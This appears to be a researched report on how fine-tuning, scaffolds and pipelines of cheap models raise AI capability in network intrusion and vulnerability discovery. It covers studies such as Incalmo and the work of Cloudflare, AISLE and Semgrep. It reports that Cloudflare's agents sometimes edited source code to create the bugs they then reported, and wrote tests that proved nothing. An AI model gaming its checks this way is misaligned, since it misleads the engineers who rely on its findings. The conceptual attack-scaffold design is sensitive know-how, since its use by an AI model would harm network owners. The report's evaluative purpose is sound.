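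A specialist can still be useful to its owner. With only five rounds, the small model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%, and its running cost per success was about 83 times lower. The team estimates that training the final version cost about $121, excluding the experiments that led to it. The training also made the model less dependent on its instructions. When the team replaced a detailed prompt with a minimal one, the original model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, whereas the final model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% across three prompts. A user who can retrain M can therefore train into it part of what a good scaffold supplies.

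The machines were all vulnerable and undefended, and the task began after a break-in. The experiment did not measure whether the model would stop or falsely report success on a machine with no weakness.

Large developers have adopted this sort of training too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning in which the agent must trigger a real software flaw that someone has already described. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the checker has to identify the crash caused by that flaw, or the training will reward the wrong behaviour. Xiaomi trained for these skills on purpose, which Anthropic says it did not do.

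### Specialist knowledge without attacks

People often cite IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, as evidence that small models can match large ones. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing open-weight models on security questions with worked answers, in a format that human experts helped design.

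The clearest success was in root-cause mapping, where the model reads a record of a known vulnerability and picks the underlying class of weakness from a standard catalogue. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 87.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's specialist model Sec-Gemini v1. The smallest version rose from 50.0% before training to 81.2% after, slightly above the 80.0% scored by gpt-oss-120b, a model about 30 times its size. On multiple-choice questions about attackers and their methods, the 20-billion version came second to Sec-Gemini v1. In two more applied tests, matching threat reports to attack techniques and adjusting severity ratings to a particular product, every version improved on the model it came from.

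The gains averaged 7 to 14 points across nine tests, but the largest model's score on a broad test of security knowledge fell from 90.2% to 89.1%. The models used for comparison were older ones, even by the standards of late 2025, and everyone on the team works for IBM.

In root-cause mapping, the model only has to label a flaw that someone else has already found and described. An attacker has to find a flaw that still exists on a particular system, get a working exploit to run there, and adapt when a step fails. A high labelling score is weak evidence of these abilities, because the model never acts on an environment or has to recover from its own mistakes. Levi and colleagues built the models for defenders and say they avoided training offensive skills, though they accept that attackers could misuse the added knowledge. CyberPal is good evidence that cheap training can make a small model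 excellent at one stage of a pipeline, such as sorting reports, but not that the model could run the attack.

### One name, several models

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at different moments. Two checkpoints can share a public name but differ in what they can do.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but had not completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new release.

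With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the first range is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI does not explain what Anthropic had changed.

More training can also make a model worse. In the Vienna experiment, success on unfamiliar machines peaked and then declined, while success on the training machines stayed high. In one variant that the team rejected, success on unfamiliar machines fell from 90% at the best checkpoint to 75% at the last. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would have underestimated the best model from that training run.

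A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a small test may not measure even that checkpoint accurately. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a tester who makes three attempts has a 34% chance of seeing no success. Published results would be more useful if they identified the checkpoint as well as the model. A developer that continues training a model after a test needs to repeat the test.

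### Open weights and access through a provider

When a model runs only on its provider's computers, outsiders can alter it only through any training service the provider offers. The provider can test a new checkpoint before customers get it, watch how they use it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can also replace the model without changing its name, in which case an outside tester's earlier results may no longer apply.

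The published file of an open-weight model stays the same, so a test of that file does not go out of date in this way. But *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how whoever holds the file controls all later training, including its data, goal and length. M′ in the formula for the elicitation gap therefore covers every version that a user could afford to make. The developer also cannot withdraw the original file when someone finds a better method. OpenAI's study estimated M′ with 2025 methods and a simple scaffold, so its result holds only for attackers who can do no better.

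The study also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to the models already available. A series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

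## What tools, memory and planning add to a model

An attacker who can't retrain a model can still change the scaffold around it (H in S(M, H, B, E)). A scaffold has several parts. The *tool interface* determines which actions the model can request and how much each one does. *Stored state* is a record, kept outside the prompt, of what the system has learned. A *planner* chooses the next goal, and *specialised executors* turn that goal into commands.

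The most detailed evidence on what these parts add to a cyber operation comes from Incalmo, a scaffold that Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed for attacking networks of many machines. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) recorded how models failed in existing scaffolds, designed parts to fix those failures, then removed some of the parts to see how much each had helped.

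### How models fail in a plain shell

Companies hire red teams to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. Real intrusions often pass through several machines. In the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, attackers entered through two web servers with a publicly known flaw, found unencrypted passwords on one of them, and used the passwords to copy data from 48 databases.

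To see whether models could carry out such an attack, Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. A program generated 30 of the layouts, and the team designed the other ten by hand, using earlier research and public reports of real attacks, including the one on Equifax.

The team first tried existing scaffolds on ten of the networks. The best one gave the model a shell, where it could run any command, and a prompt the team had written with an expert at a leading AI developer. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, this set-up got some data out of two of the ten networks. The logs showed four main kinds of failure.

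On the two networks where the shell did best, 47% to 90% of its commands were not part of any route to the goal, depending on the model and network. For example, models tried to guess passwords or attacked services that had no flaw.

Other tasks were relevant, but between 6% and 41% of them failed because the model wrote incorrect commands. When a bad command makes an exploit fail, the attacker also can't discover the rest of the route beyond that machine.

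The model also had trouble keeping access. After breaking into a machine, it often repeated the exploit for every further command instead of setting up a lasting connection. Repeating the exploit became less reliable with each machine added to the chain.

Finally, the prompt grew long. In one run, the model issued 108 commands and its context reached 54,000 tokens. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long contexts make it hard for a model to keep to a plan, although they did not test that separately.

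### How Incalmo divides the work

Incalmo has the model write short Python functions instead of using a shell. These functions combine five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying data out. Ordinary programs with no language model inside carry out the tasks. If a function includes a move to a certain server, for instance, a program looks up the known flaws that could give access, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it.

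| Failure in a plain shell | Part of Incalmo that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant actions | A planner restricted to five tasks, and an attack graph that suggests routes between machines |
| Wrong commands | Ordinary programs that carry out each task |
| Lost access | A command-and-control server that maintains a connection to each compromised machine |
| Overfull context | A database of discovered facts, which the model queries when it needs one |

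The attack graph shows which machines an attacker could reach from which others, given the flaws found so far. Incalmo updates the graph and the database during the attack, so the model's prompt doesn't need to include every scan result.

### Success on 37 networks instead of three

With Sonnet 4 as its planner, Incalmo reached at least one critical asset, meaning a key machine or set of data, on 37 of the 40 networks. The same model in the plain shell did so on three. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network, and one success was enough to count.

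That rule is generous, because a system that succeeds in one trial out of five on average has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent trials. But Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 of the networks, so repeated attempts explain little of its lead. Across the five trials, it collected every critical asset on nine networks and at least half of them on 21. The shell collected no more than 24% on any network. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than about $15 in model fees.

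The model's three failures were on networks that required one scan from outside and another from inside. It did not seem to account for scans giving different results from different places. On some other networks, it stopped after obtaining one asset, even though the attack graph could have shown it further routes.

Singer and colleagues then tried ten models as the planner on ten of the networks. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and included small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Each model succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. In one trial, Haiku wasted 35 minutes by infecting the same 15 web servers twice, but it still got the data.

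Some articles about Incalmo give different totals because they describe an earlier version of the study. Anthropic's summary of that version covers six models and ten networks, five of which were fully compromised and four partly.

### What happened without each part

In the first of three further experiments, the team replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. The models could still use the database and the attack graph. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks, a worse result than Sonnet 4 had in the plain shell.

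The small actions came with their commands already written, so bad syntax can't have been the main problem. More likely, the models could not choose and order enough of the actions correctly. Moving to another machine takes one request in the full version of Incalmo but several with the smaller actions, and each extra request is another chance to make a mistake. The models also could no longer run whatever shell commands they chose, which may have hurt their performance.

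In the second experiment, the models kept the five tasks but could not consult the database or the attack graph. They succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. This drop probably understates the value of stored state, because the executor programs still used both services.

In the third experiment, the team replaced executor programs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that also did the planning. The system failed on all three networks tested when agents replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when an agent replaced only the program for moving between machines. The model could therefore do one of the hardest jobs if reliable programs did the rest. When no part is reliable, errors add up as they do over the steps of a long task. The team also limited each agent to ten interactions per task to save money, so some agents may have run out of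 turns before they could recover from a mistake.

Research on other kinds of agents suggests that the design of each part of a scaffold matters as much as whether the part is there at all. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts one at a time to a minimal coding agent, which had to rebuild whole programs after observing how the originals behaved. They used two strong open-weight models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

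| Part added | Change in score, Qwen3.7-Max | Change in score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 points | +3.54 points |
| Helper agents with jobs specific to the task | +5.91 points | +4.46 points |
| Compression of the agent's history | −4.86 points | −3.85 points |
| All parts together | +7.37 points | +6.21 points |

Compressing the history cut input tokens by more than half, but Hu and colleagues think it also removed requirements the agent needed later. Incalmo's database is less likely to cause this problem because the model can look up a fact again. A simple to-do list for planning helped only a little, and general-purpose helper agents lowered the scores.

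The added parts also changed how the agent explored. In one case, the minimal agent ran the original program 133 times and then wrote a version that passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts in place, the agent ran the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%.

Memory made an even larger difference in *NetAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that looks for web attacks in network traffic. When the developers replaced its structured memory with plain notes, its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by about 36 points. The agent could no longer reconcile contradictory conclusions from different rounds.

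### Whose capability was it?

Much of the attack skill in the Incalmo experiments came from human-written code, which contained the exploits, interpreted the scans and determined how to get data off the network. The model chose what to attempt next. Small models did this nearly as well as large ones, so it can't have required much ability that only large models have.

The hand-written code was not enough alone. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an automated attack tool with more than 1,000 actions and no language model. It failed too, and often attacked the attacker's own machine. Incalmo uses some of Caldera's components. In an example run on the Equifax-style network, Sonnet 4 had Incalmo infect one web server, found no way onward from it, and switched to the other. Much of the model's contribution may have been reacting to results in this way.

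Caldera's programs still differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution. A better control would keep Incalmo's programs and replace the model with a fixed rule, such as always following the first route the attack graph suggests. If that version also succeeded on more than 30 networks, the model would account for little of the success. The published experiments changed the model and removed parts of the scaffold, but did not include this control.

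The results on the 37 networks don't show that Sonnet 4 could break into most companies. All the attacks used known vulnerabilities, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attacking real networks would require new tools. The network layouts were new to the system, but its programs could handle the kinds of flaw they contained.

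For estimating risk, though, who supplied the skill matters less than whether an attacker can get it. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code for defenders to use, but others can use it too. An attacker who adds a cheap model gets both the planning and the hand-written expertise. A test of the cheap model in a plain shell would have measured neither Incalmo's programs nor how well the model could direct them.

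People may not have to write the scaffold code themselves. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models that built scaffolds for a smaller one, GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these scaffolds, the small model beat the full GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. None of the benchmarks involved security, and human-designed scaffolds kept an advantage where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed code. Still, a user might need a strong model only once, to build the scaffold, and could then run a cheap model inside it.

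### When models plan, write the commands and check the results

Most agents have no library of reliable attack programs. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied one in which the language model plans each step and writes the commands. An executor runs them, and then the same model, acting as a validator, judges from the output whether the step succeeded. The study was a project of Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

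The team used two scenarios on a simulated Windows network with no defender. In both, the attacker started with access to one machine and had to obtain credentials and move to others. The model worked in three modes. In the first, a human expert gave it an ordered list of subtasks. In the second, it wrote its own list from a stated objective. In the third, it had only the objective and whatever it could observe from the first machine.

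For each model and mode, the researchers chose the run that had made the most progress and used five other language models to judge what had held it back. In the first scenario, when the agents had an expert's list, the judges most often identified badly constructed commands. When the agents wrote their own lists, the judges identified planning as the problem. A typical error was assuming that one user's credentials would also work for another.

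This fits the Incalmo results, where ordinary programs handled the commands and the remaining mistakes were about strategy. But the pattern was nearly reversed in the second scenario, where the judges mostly blamed planning or a failure to recover from errors with the expert's list, and execution with the agents' own lists. No agent reached the last three of the expert's ten subtasks. A good plan was therefore not enough for an agent that couldn't establish the conditions for the next step.

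The agents retried often, but many retries only changed the wording or the tool and kept the same false assumption. In the second scenario, none of the four main models showed meaningful adaptation in any of the 20 judgments, even with the expert's list. Retries like these help far less than the earlier arithmetic for long tasks suggests. One exception was in the first scenario, where Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on one way of obtaining credentials, switched to another and completed the objective.

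Some validators also accepted the creation of a file, or the start of a process, as proof that a step had worked, so the agent continued from a position it had not reached. In every setting, at least 72% of the judgments were that the validator or the surrounding framework had contributed to the problems.

Independent checks may make findings more accurate. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a preprint on a harness called NeuroSploit, reports that 90% to 97% of findings were correct when several models voted on them and fixed programs verified them. Without these checks, the figure was 53% to 72%. The comparison adds both checks at once, so it can't show whether the voting or the programs helped more.

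Lohrasbi and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis, not a ranking of models or proof of what caused the failures. They looked only at the best runs, and no human experts confirmed the judges' opinions. Removing a single judge could have changed the leading diagnosis or produced a tie on about half of the main panels.

In this study, GPT-4o mini made little progress because it failed to produce output in the structure that the executor required. The same model succeeded on at least six of ten networks when it served as Incalmo's planner. The networks were different, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that an unsuitable interface can badly hold back a small model.

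### Cato Networks' attack stack

Cato Networks goes further in *The Agentic Attacker* (Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that "the stack mattered more than the model". In the test mentioned earlier, this stack, or scaffold, gave GPT-5.5 an agent platform, attack tools and written guidance.

According to CyberScoop, the agent began with an attack machine, the target's public address and one set of low-level credentials, as if stolen through a phishing email. It had no map of the internal network and no planned route. The fastest successful run started from a single prompt and gained control of the whole Windows domain.

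Mittelman and colleagues say early runs failed and later ones succeeded mainly because of better guidance, context, tools and orchestration. This is evidence that H mattered, but not that it mattered more than M. The team used GPT-5.5 and a cyber version of it, both strong models. To compare the two factors, it would also have needed to test much weaker models in the finished stack, as Singer and colleagues did with Incalmo. One of the Cato researchers told CyberScoop he expected other models to achieve similar results, but that was a prediction.

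Cato's summary also doesn't give the number of failed runs or a success rate. The people who improved the guidance had seen the earlier attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from their knowledge of that network. An attacker facing an unfamiliar company would not have that advantage.

When an expected route failed, GPT-5.5 sometimes built another, including a new path for moving data out of the network. Lohrasbi and colleagues seldom saw this kind of adaptation. The difference could be because GPT-5.5 is newer than the models in the Canadian study or because Cato's guidance was better.

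### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Elaborate scaffolds could become unnecessary if models learn to do what scaffolds now do for them. Anthropic tested this on Singer and colleagues' simulation of the Equifax network. In a plain shell, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted, and gave up before finding the target. With the Incalmo scaffold, the same model copied data from all 48 databases. Using only the shell, the newer Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable software, wrote a working exploit and copied data from at least two databases. It could therefore supply some of the technical knowledge that Incalmo's programs had provided.

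Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the barriers to using AI in cyberattacks are "rapidly coming down". However, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five trials on the Equifax network. Without the Incalmo toolkit, it could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine simulated networks that Anthropic tested. Better models had reduced the need for Incalmo on some networks but not on most.

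*Cochise* (2026) describes a similar change in tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission. Researchers gradually replaced complex early harnesses with simpler ones and more capable models. The paper also cites evidence that extra layers like Incalmo's still help smaller models on networks with many machines.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, asked how much specialised scaffolds add in a fair comparison. They ran GPT-5 in three ordinary coding agents, with no parts designed for security, and tested them on 104 web security challenges. In a single pass, Codex solved 70 challenges, OpenCode 57 and Pi 58. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt did not improve its score.

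Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with published results for two specialised systems, using the closest available models, and found that specialised scaffolds could still help. But newer models improved Codex's score substantially without any change to the scaffold. Many claims about security scaffolds are based on comparing a new scaffold that has a strong model with an old one that has a weaker model, so part of the improvement attributed to the scaffold comes from the model. Comparing a scaffold with a bare model is also misleading, because even a standard coding agent can run commands and correct its mistakes.

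The three coding agents also differed by up to 13 challenges in that pass, although they had the same model and the same spending limit per challenge. Codex used more of its allowance and cost about 2.3 times as much per pass as the other two, so some of its lead may have come from using more computing rather than from a better interface.

Software engineering has more data on this question. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores on a set of software repairs. Depending on the scaffold, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% with the older GPT-4o and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range mixes two versions of Opus, so it only roughly shows the scaffold's effect. The survey also found that complicated scaffolds were not reliably better than simple ones with well-chosen tools.

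Hu and colleagues tested this more carefully, running ten models in both a minimal scaffold and an elaborate one. On software repairs, the elaborate scaffold added 6 points to the weakest Qwen model's score but only 2.67 to the strongest's. Among the DeepSeek models, it helped the weakest very little, the middle ones more, and the strongest hardly at all (34.3% versus 33.7%). On the harder task of rebuilding whole programs, only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate scaffold.

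Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make good use of a complex scaffold, while a strong one may not need it for a familiar task. That would explain why Starace found no general decline in scaffold effects among better models. It also fits an experiment cited in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), in which models with 2 to 3 billion parameters could do worse with a minimal shell than with simple prompting.

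A better model may no longer need a scaffold for one task but become able to use it for a harder one. Weaker models may need a simpler interface instead of more features. Incalmo reduced a long series of commands to five kinds of request, which may be why small models did so well with it.

Attacks across several machines are still difficult for some 2026 models in a basic loop. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install software that keeps their access to a system. On 65 tasks involving several machines, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each carried out installation steps on at least one target in 67.7% of tasks, but they differed considerably in how often they met all the requirements. Incalmo's command-and-control server handles the related problem of keeping connections open, but nobody has shown that it would overcome this difficulty.

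The best models are also now much more capable than those in the Incalmo study, which date from 2024 and 2025. Mythos Preview, for example, has since completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. Incalmo's results are therefore a better guide to what a scaffold can do for an ordinary model than to how much help the best models now need.

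## How pipelines of cheap models find software flaws

A pipeline can divide up a search for flaws in source code, much as Incalmo divides up an attack. A program of several hundred thousand lines won't fit usefully into one prompt, but the pipeline can ask a model thousands of narrow questions about it, each in a separate prompt.

In April 2026, security companies began to argue publicly about how good the model in such a pipeline has to be. Anthropic had just limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Within two days AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, published tests in which small, cheap models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. If cheap models in a good pipeline can find the same flaws, restricting one strong model does less to hold attackers back.

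### Cloudflare's eight stages

Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, ran a pipeline on more than fifty of its own code repositories and described it in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository. Cloudflare estimates that one such session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the context window fills up.

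Suppose a shared library contains a function that copies data from a network message into a fixed-size area of memory without checking the length. In the first stage, *recon*, agents read the repository and describe its parts, including where outside data enters and which components trust each other. They also list tasks, each pairing one class of flaw with one area of the code, such as memory errors in message handling.

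In the *hunt* stage, about fifty agents work through these tasks at once. One of them examines the copying function and compiles a small test program to check whether a long message would overrun the memory. Cloudflare got much better results from narrow requests like this than from a general instruction to find vulnerabilities, which made the model search aimlessly.

In the *validate* stage, another agent rereads the code and tries to disprove the finding. It has a different prompt and cannot report new flaws. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling a single agent to be careful. The *gapfill* stage sends agents back to areas that the hunters searched only partly, because the model tended to drift towards types of flaw it had already found. *Dedupe* merges findings that have the same cause.

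An overflow in the library is dangerous only if an outsider's data can reach it. In the *trace* stage, which Cloudflare considers the most important, agents search each program that uses the library for a path from outside input to the faulty function. If they find one, the *feedback* stage adds new hunting tasks for that program. The *report* stage then writes up the results in a fixed format.

A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) described a larger version that had covered 128 repositories. A separate triage system decides which findings are real, how urgent they are and who should repair them. It uses a different model, so that the model that found a flaw does not also make the final decision about it. One agent checks whether the flaw still exists in the latest code and whether anyone could reach it in the running service. Another drafts a repair,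 which a person must review.

The larger version also requires every confirmed finding to come with a test that demonstrates the flaw when run on the unaltered code. Cloudflare insists on unaltered code because agents sometimes edited the source to make an exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Other agents wrote tests that ran correctly but didn't prove a flaw, such as one showing that a function for executing commands executes commands. So before filing a finding, an agent must state who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw lets them cross.

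By June, the discovery system had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. The triage system, which also took findings from another source, held 13,841 findings. It removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong repository, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on.

These figures show how much the filters removed, but not how accurate the filters were. Models made most of the judgements, and Cloudflare does not give the share of the 7,245 that engineers later confirmed. It reports that the rejection rate at validation fell from 40% to 11% and credits better information from the recon stage, though a more lenient validator would also lower the rate. Cloudflare does not say how many flaws the system misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare against. It also has a commercial interest in the approach, because it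 now offers its customers a related service.

Cloudflare ran all this on whichever frontier model suited it best at the time. Its experience is good evidence that dividing up the work helps, but it doesn't show whether cheap models could search for the flaws.

### AISLE's tests of cheap models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, reports that the company tested the detection step alone. It took flaws that Anthropic had publicised with Mythos Preview, extracted the relevant code, and sent it to small or cheap models in single requests without tools.

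One of the flaws was a 17-year-old memory overflow in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight models recognised it when their prompt included the function containing it. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

Results varied widely on a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. To explain the flaw, a model had to identify a missing check, work out how a comparison goes wrong when two numbers are very far apart, and trace the consequences to a crash. AISLE gave gpt-oss-120b an A+ for reconstructing the whole chain and Kimi K2 an A− for reconstructing part of it. The other six models received grades from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

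AISLE also tested models on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't, because it discards the user's input before the dangerous step. gpt-oss-20b identified this correctly, while gpt-oss-120b and many larger commercial models did not. Fort concludes that cyber capability is "jagged", with no model best at everything. The rankings changed from task to task, but each task was a single piece of code, and many models had only one try at it. AISLE first ran the Java test in May 2025, and Anthropic's newer models passed it by April 2026.

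After AISLE published these results, a reader called Chase Brower pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran six of the models three times each on both versions:

| Model | Flaw reported in original code | Flaw wrongly reported in repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
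| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B− |

The six models reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code, and five of them did so at least once. Three reported a flaw in every run, whether or not the code had been repaired. These three had explained the real overflow correctly in the first test, so they weren't simply guessing, but a user could not tell from their reports whether the function was safe.

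Even gpt-oss-120b's perfect record comes from only three runs. A model that raised false alarms 63% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in three runs.

### How real flaws get lost among false alarms

Fort argues that low prices make up for lower intelligence, because a defender can have cheap models scan everything instead of choosing where to aim an expensive one. At gpt-oss-20b's price, reading 10,000 functions of 2,000 tokens each would cost only about $2.20. But nearly all functions in a mature program are sound, so scanning everything gives the model thousands of chances to report a flaw that doesn't exist.

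Suppose ten of the 10,000 functions are flawed. The model flags all ten, along with 67% of the sound functions, the false-alarm rate in AISLE's 18 runs. Each alert then goes through two filters, such as a second model that tries to refute it and a test that runs the code. Each filter lets through 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| After this step | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
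|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | about 6,700 | 0.15% |
| First filter | 9 | about 67 | 12% |
| Second filter | about 8 | fewer than 1 | 92% |

A person who spent ten minutes on each alert from the detection step would need more than 1,100 hours to find the ten real flaws. The two filters would leave about nine alerts to check, but they would also discard two of the real flaws on average.

An alarm from the detector multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by only 1.5 (100% divided by 67%), while each filter multiplies them by 90. Most of the pipeline's usefulness therefore comes from the steps after detection, which AISLE's first round of tests did not measure.

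The numbers are illustrative. Repaired code is harder for models to recognize as safe than ordinary code because it still looks much like the flawed version. Fort thinks AISLE's prompt also nudged the models towards reporting flaws. With a false alarm rate of 5% on ordinary code, 2% of the first alerts would be real, and a single filter would raise that share to 64%.

The filters' figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the second filter's mistakes are independent of the first's. AISLE's transcripts are a reason to doubt this for filters built from similar models. The most common false argument about the repaired function was that a length value could be negative and so pass the new check, although the program defines it as a number that can't be negative. If two models make the same mistake, the second will approve the first one's error. In the example, if the second filter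 let through half of the remaining false alerts instead of 1%, only about a fifth of the final alerts would be real. A test that runs the code is worth including because it is less likely to repeat a model's misreading of the code.

### Had isolating the function already done the work?

Critics objected that AISLE had given the models the right function, so someone had already done much of the work. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE never showed a cheap model finding these flaws when simply asked to search a large codebase. It also says that people publicly cited the tests as proof of far more than AISLE had claimed.

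Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tried to measure how much isolating the flawed function had helped. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. For each flaw, each model had eight runs on the whole source file and eight on the function alone.

When given whole files, the models named the right function as their main finding in only three of 80 runs. GPT-5.4 did so twice for FreeBSD and Qwen once for OpenBSD. In several other runs, they mentioned the right function only as a secondary finding or after reporting a different bug.

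Given only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini identified the FreeBSD overflow in every run, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus and GPT-5.4 found at least part of the mechanism in every run, while Gemini never did. DeepSeek described the whole mechanism in one run but then concluded that the code was safe.

Semgrep says in its summary that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", but the models did better than that in its function-level results. Semgrep also says that AISLE's prompts went further and described how the flaws worked. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about numbers that wrap around, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

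Fort answers the main objection by arguing that a well-designed scaffold isolates code anyway. Anthropic's set-up for Mythos Preview ranked files by how exposed they were to attack and had the model work through them. A pipeline could likewise split a program into functions and submit each one to a model, without knowing which is flawed.

This answers the point about isolation well, but not the point about hints. A pipeline can't limit its hint about wrap-around errors to the function that has one. It would have to prompt the model to check every function for every class of flaw, as Cloudflare's hunting tasks are meant to do, and each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. Some flaws also depend on how several functions interact, so the pipeline has to select what else to include with each function.

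The two sides could settle much of this by running a cheap model in a complete pipeline over all of FreeBSD and counting both the flaws found and the false alarms. Neither AISLE nor Semgrep did that in their tests, and Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview for comparison. Outside these tests, AISLE has found more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. But Fort says the company used a range of models for that work, including Anthropic's, so we can't tell from the total how much the small ones contributed.

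Semgrep recommends having an ordinary program pick out suspicious places in the code before a model looks at them. In its experience, this works better than giving the model whole files. Cloudflare connected Semgrep's analyser to its flaw-hunting agents, but the agents never called it in a month of runs.

### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Both sides also cite results from curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code for the project and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

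Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than those tools, and he thought the publicity around it was mainly marketing. He was otherwise positive about the report, which clearly described about twenty further bugs and had hardly any false positives.

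Scanning code that other tools have just cleaned is a poor test of what a model can find, because the easier flaws are gone. Stenberg makes this point and adds that one repository can't show how well the model would do on other code. The result does show that earlier tools could find many of the flaws in a well-maintained program, since they had already found so many that Mythos Preview had few left to find.

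They had not found everything, though. In a later comment, Fort reported that AISLE had searched curl again after Mythos Preview and received six new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including one for the oldest flaw anyone had found in the project. He takes this as proof that cheaper models with a good scaffold are at least as good at finding flaws. The evidence doesn't prove that, because the comparison doesn't control for budget or number of scans, and he doesn't say which models AISLE used. The curl project also uses AISLE's product, a fact AISLE mentions in its marketing.

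### Epoch AI's verdict

Epoch AI, a research organisation with no competing product, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and treated finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills.

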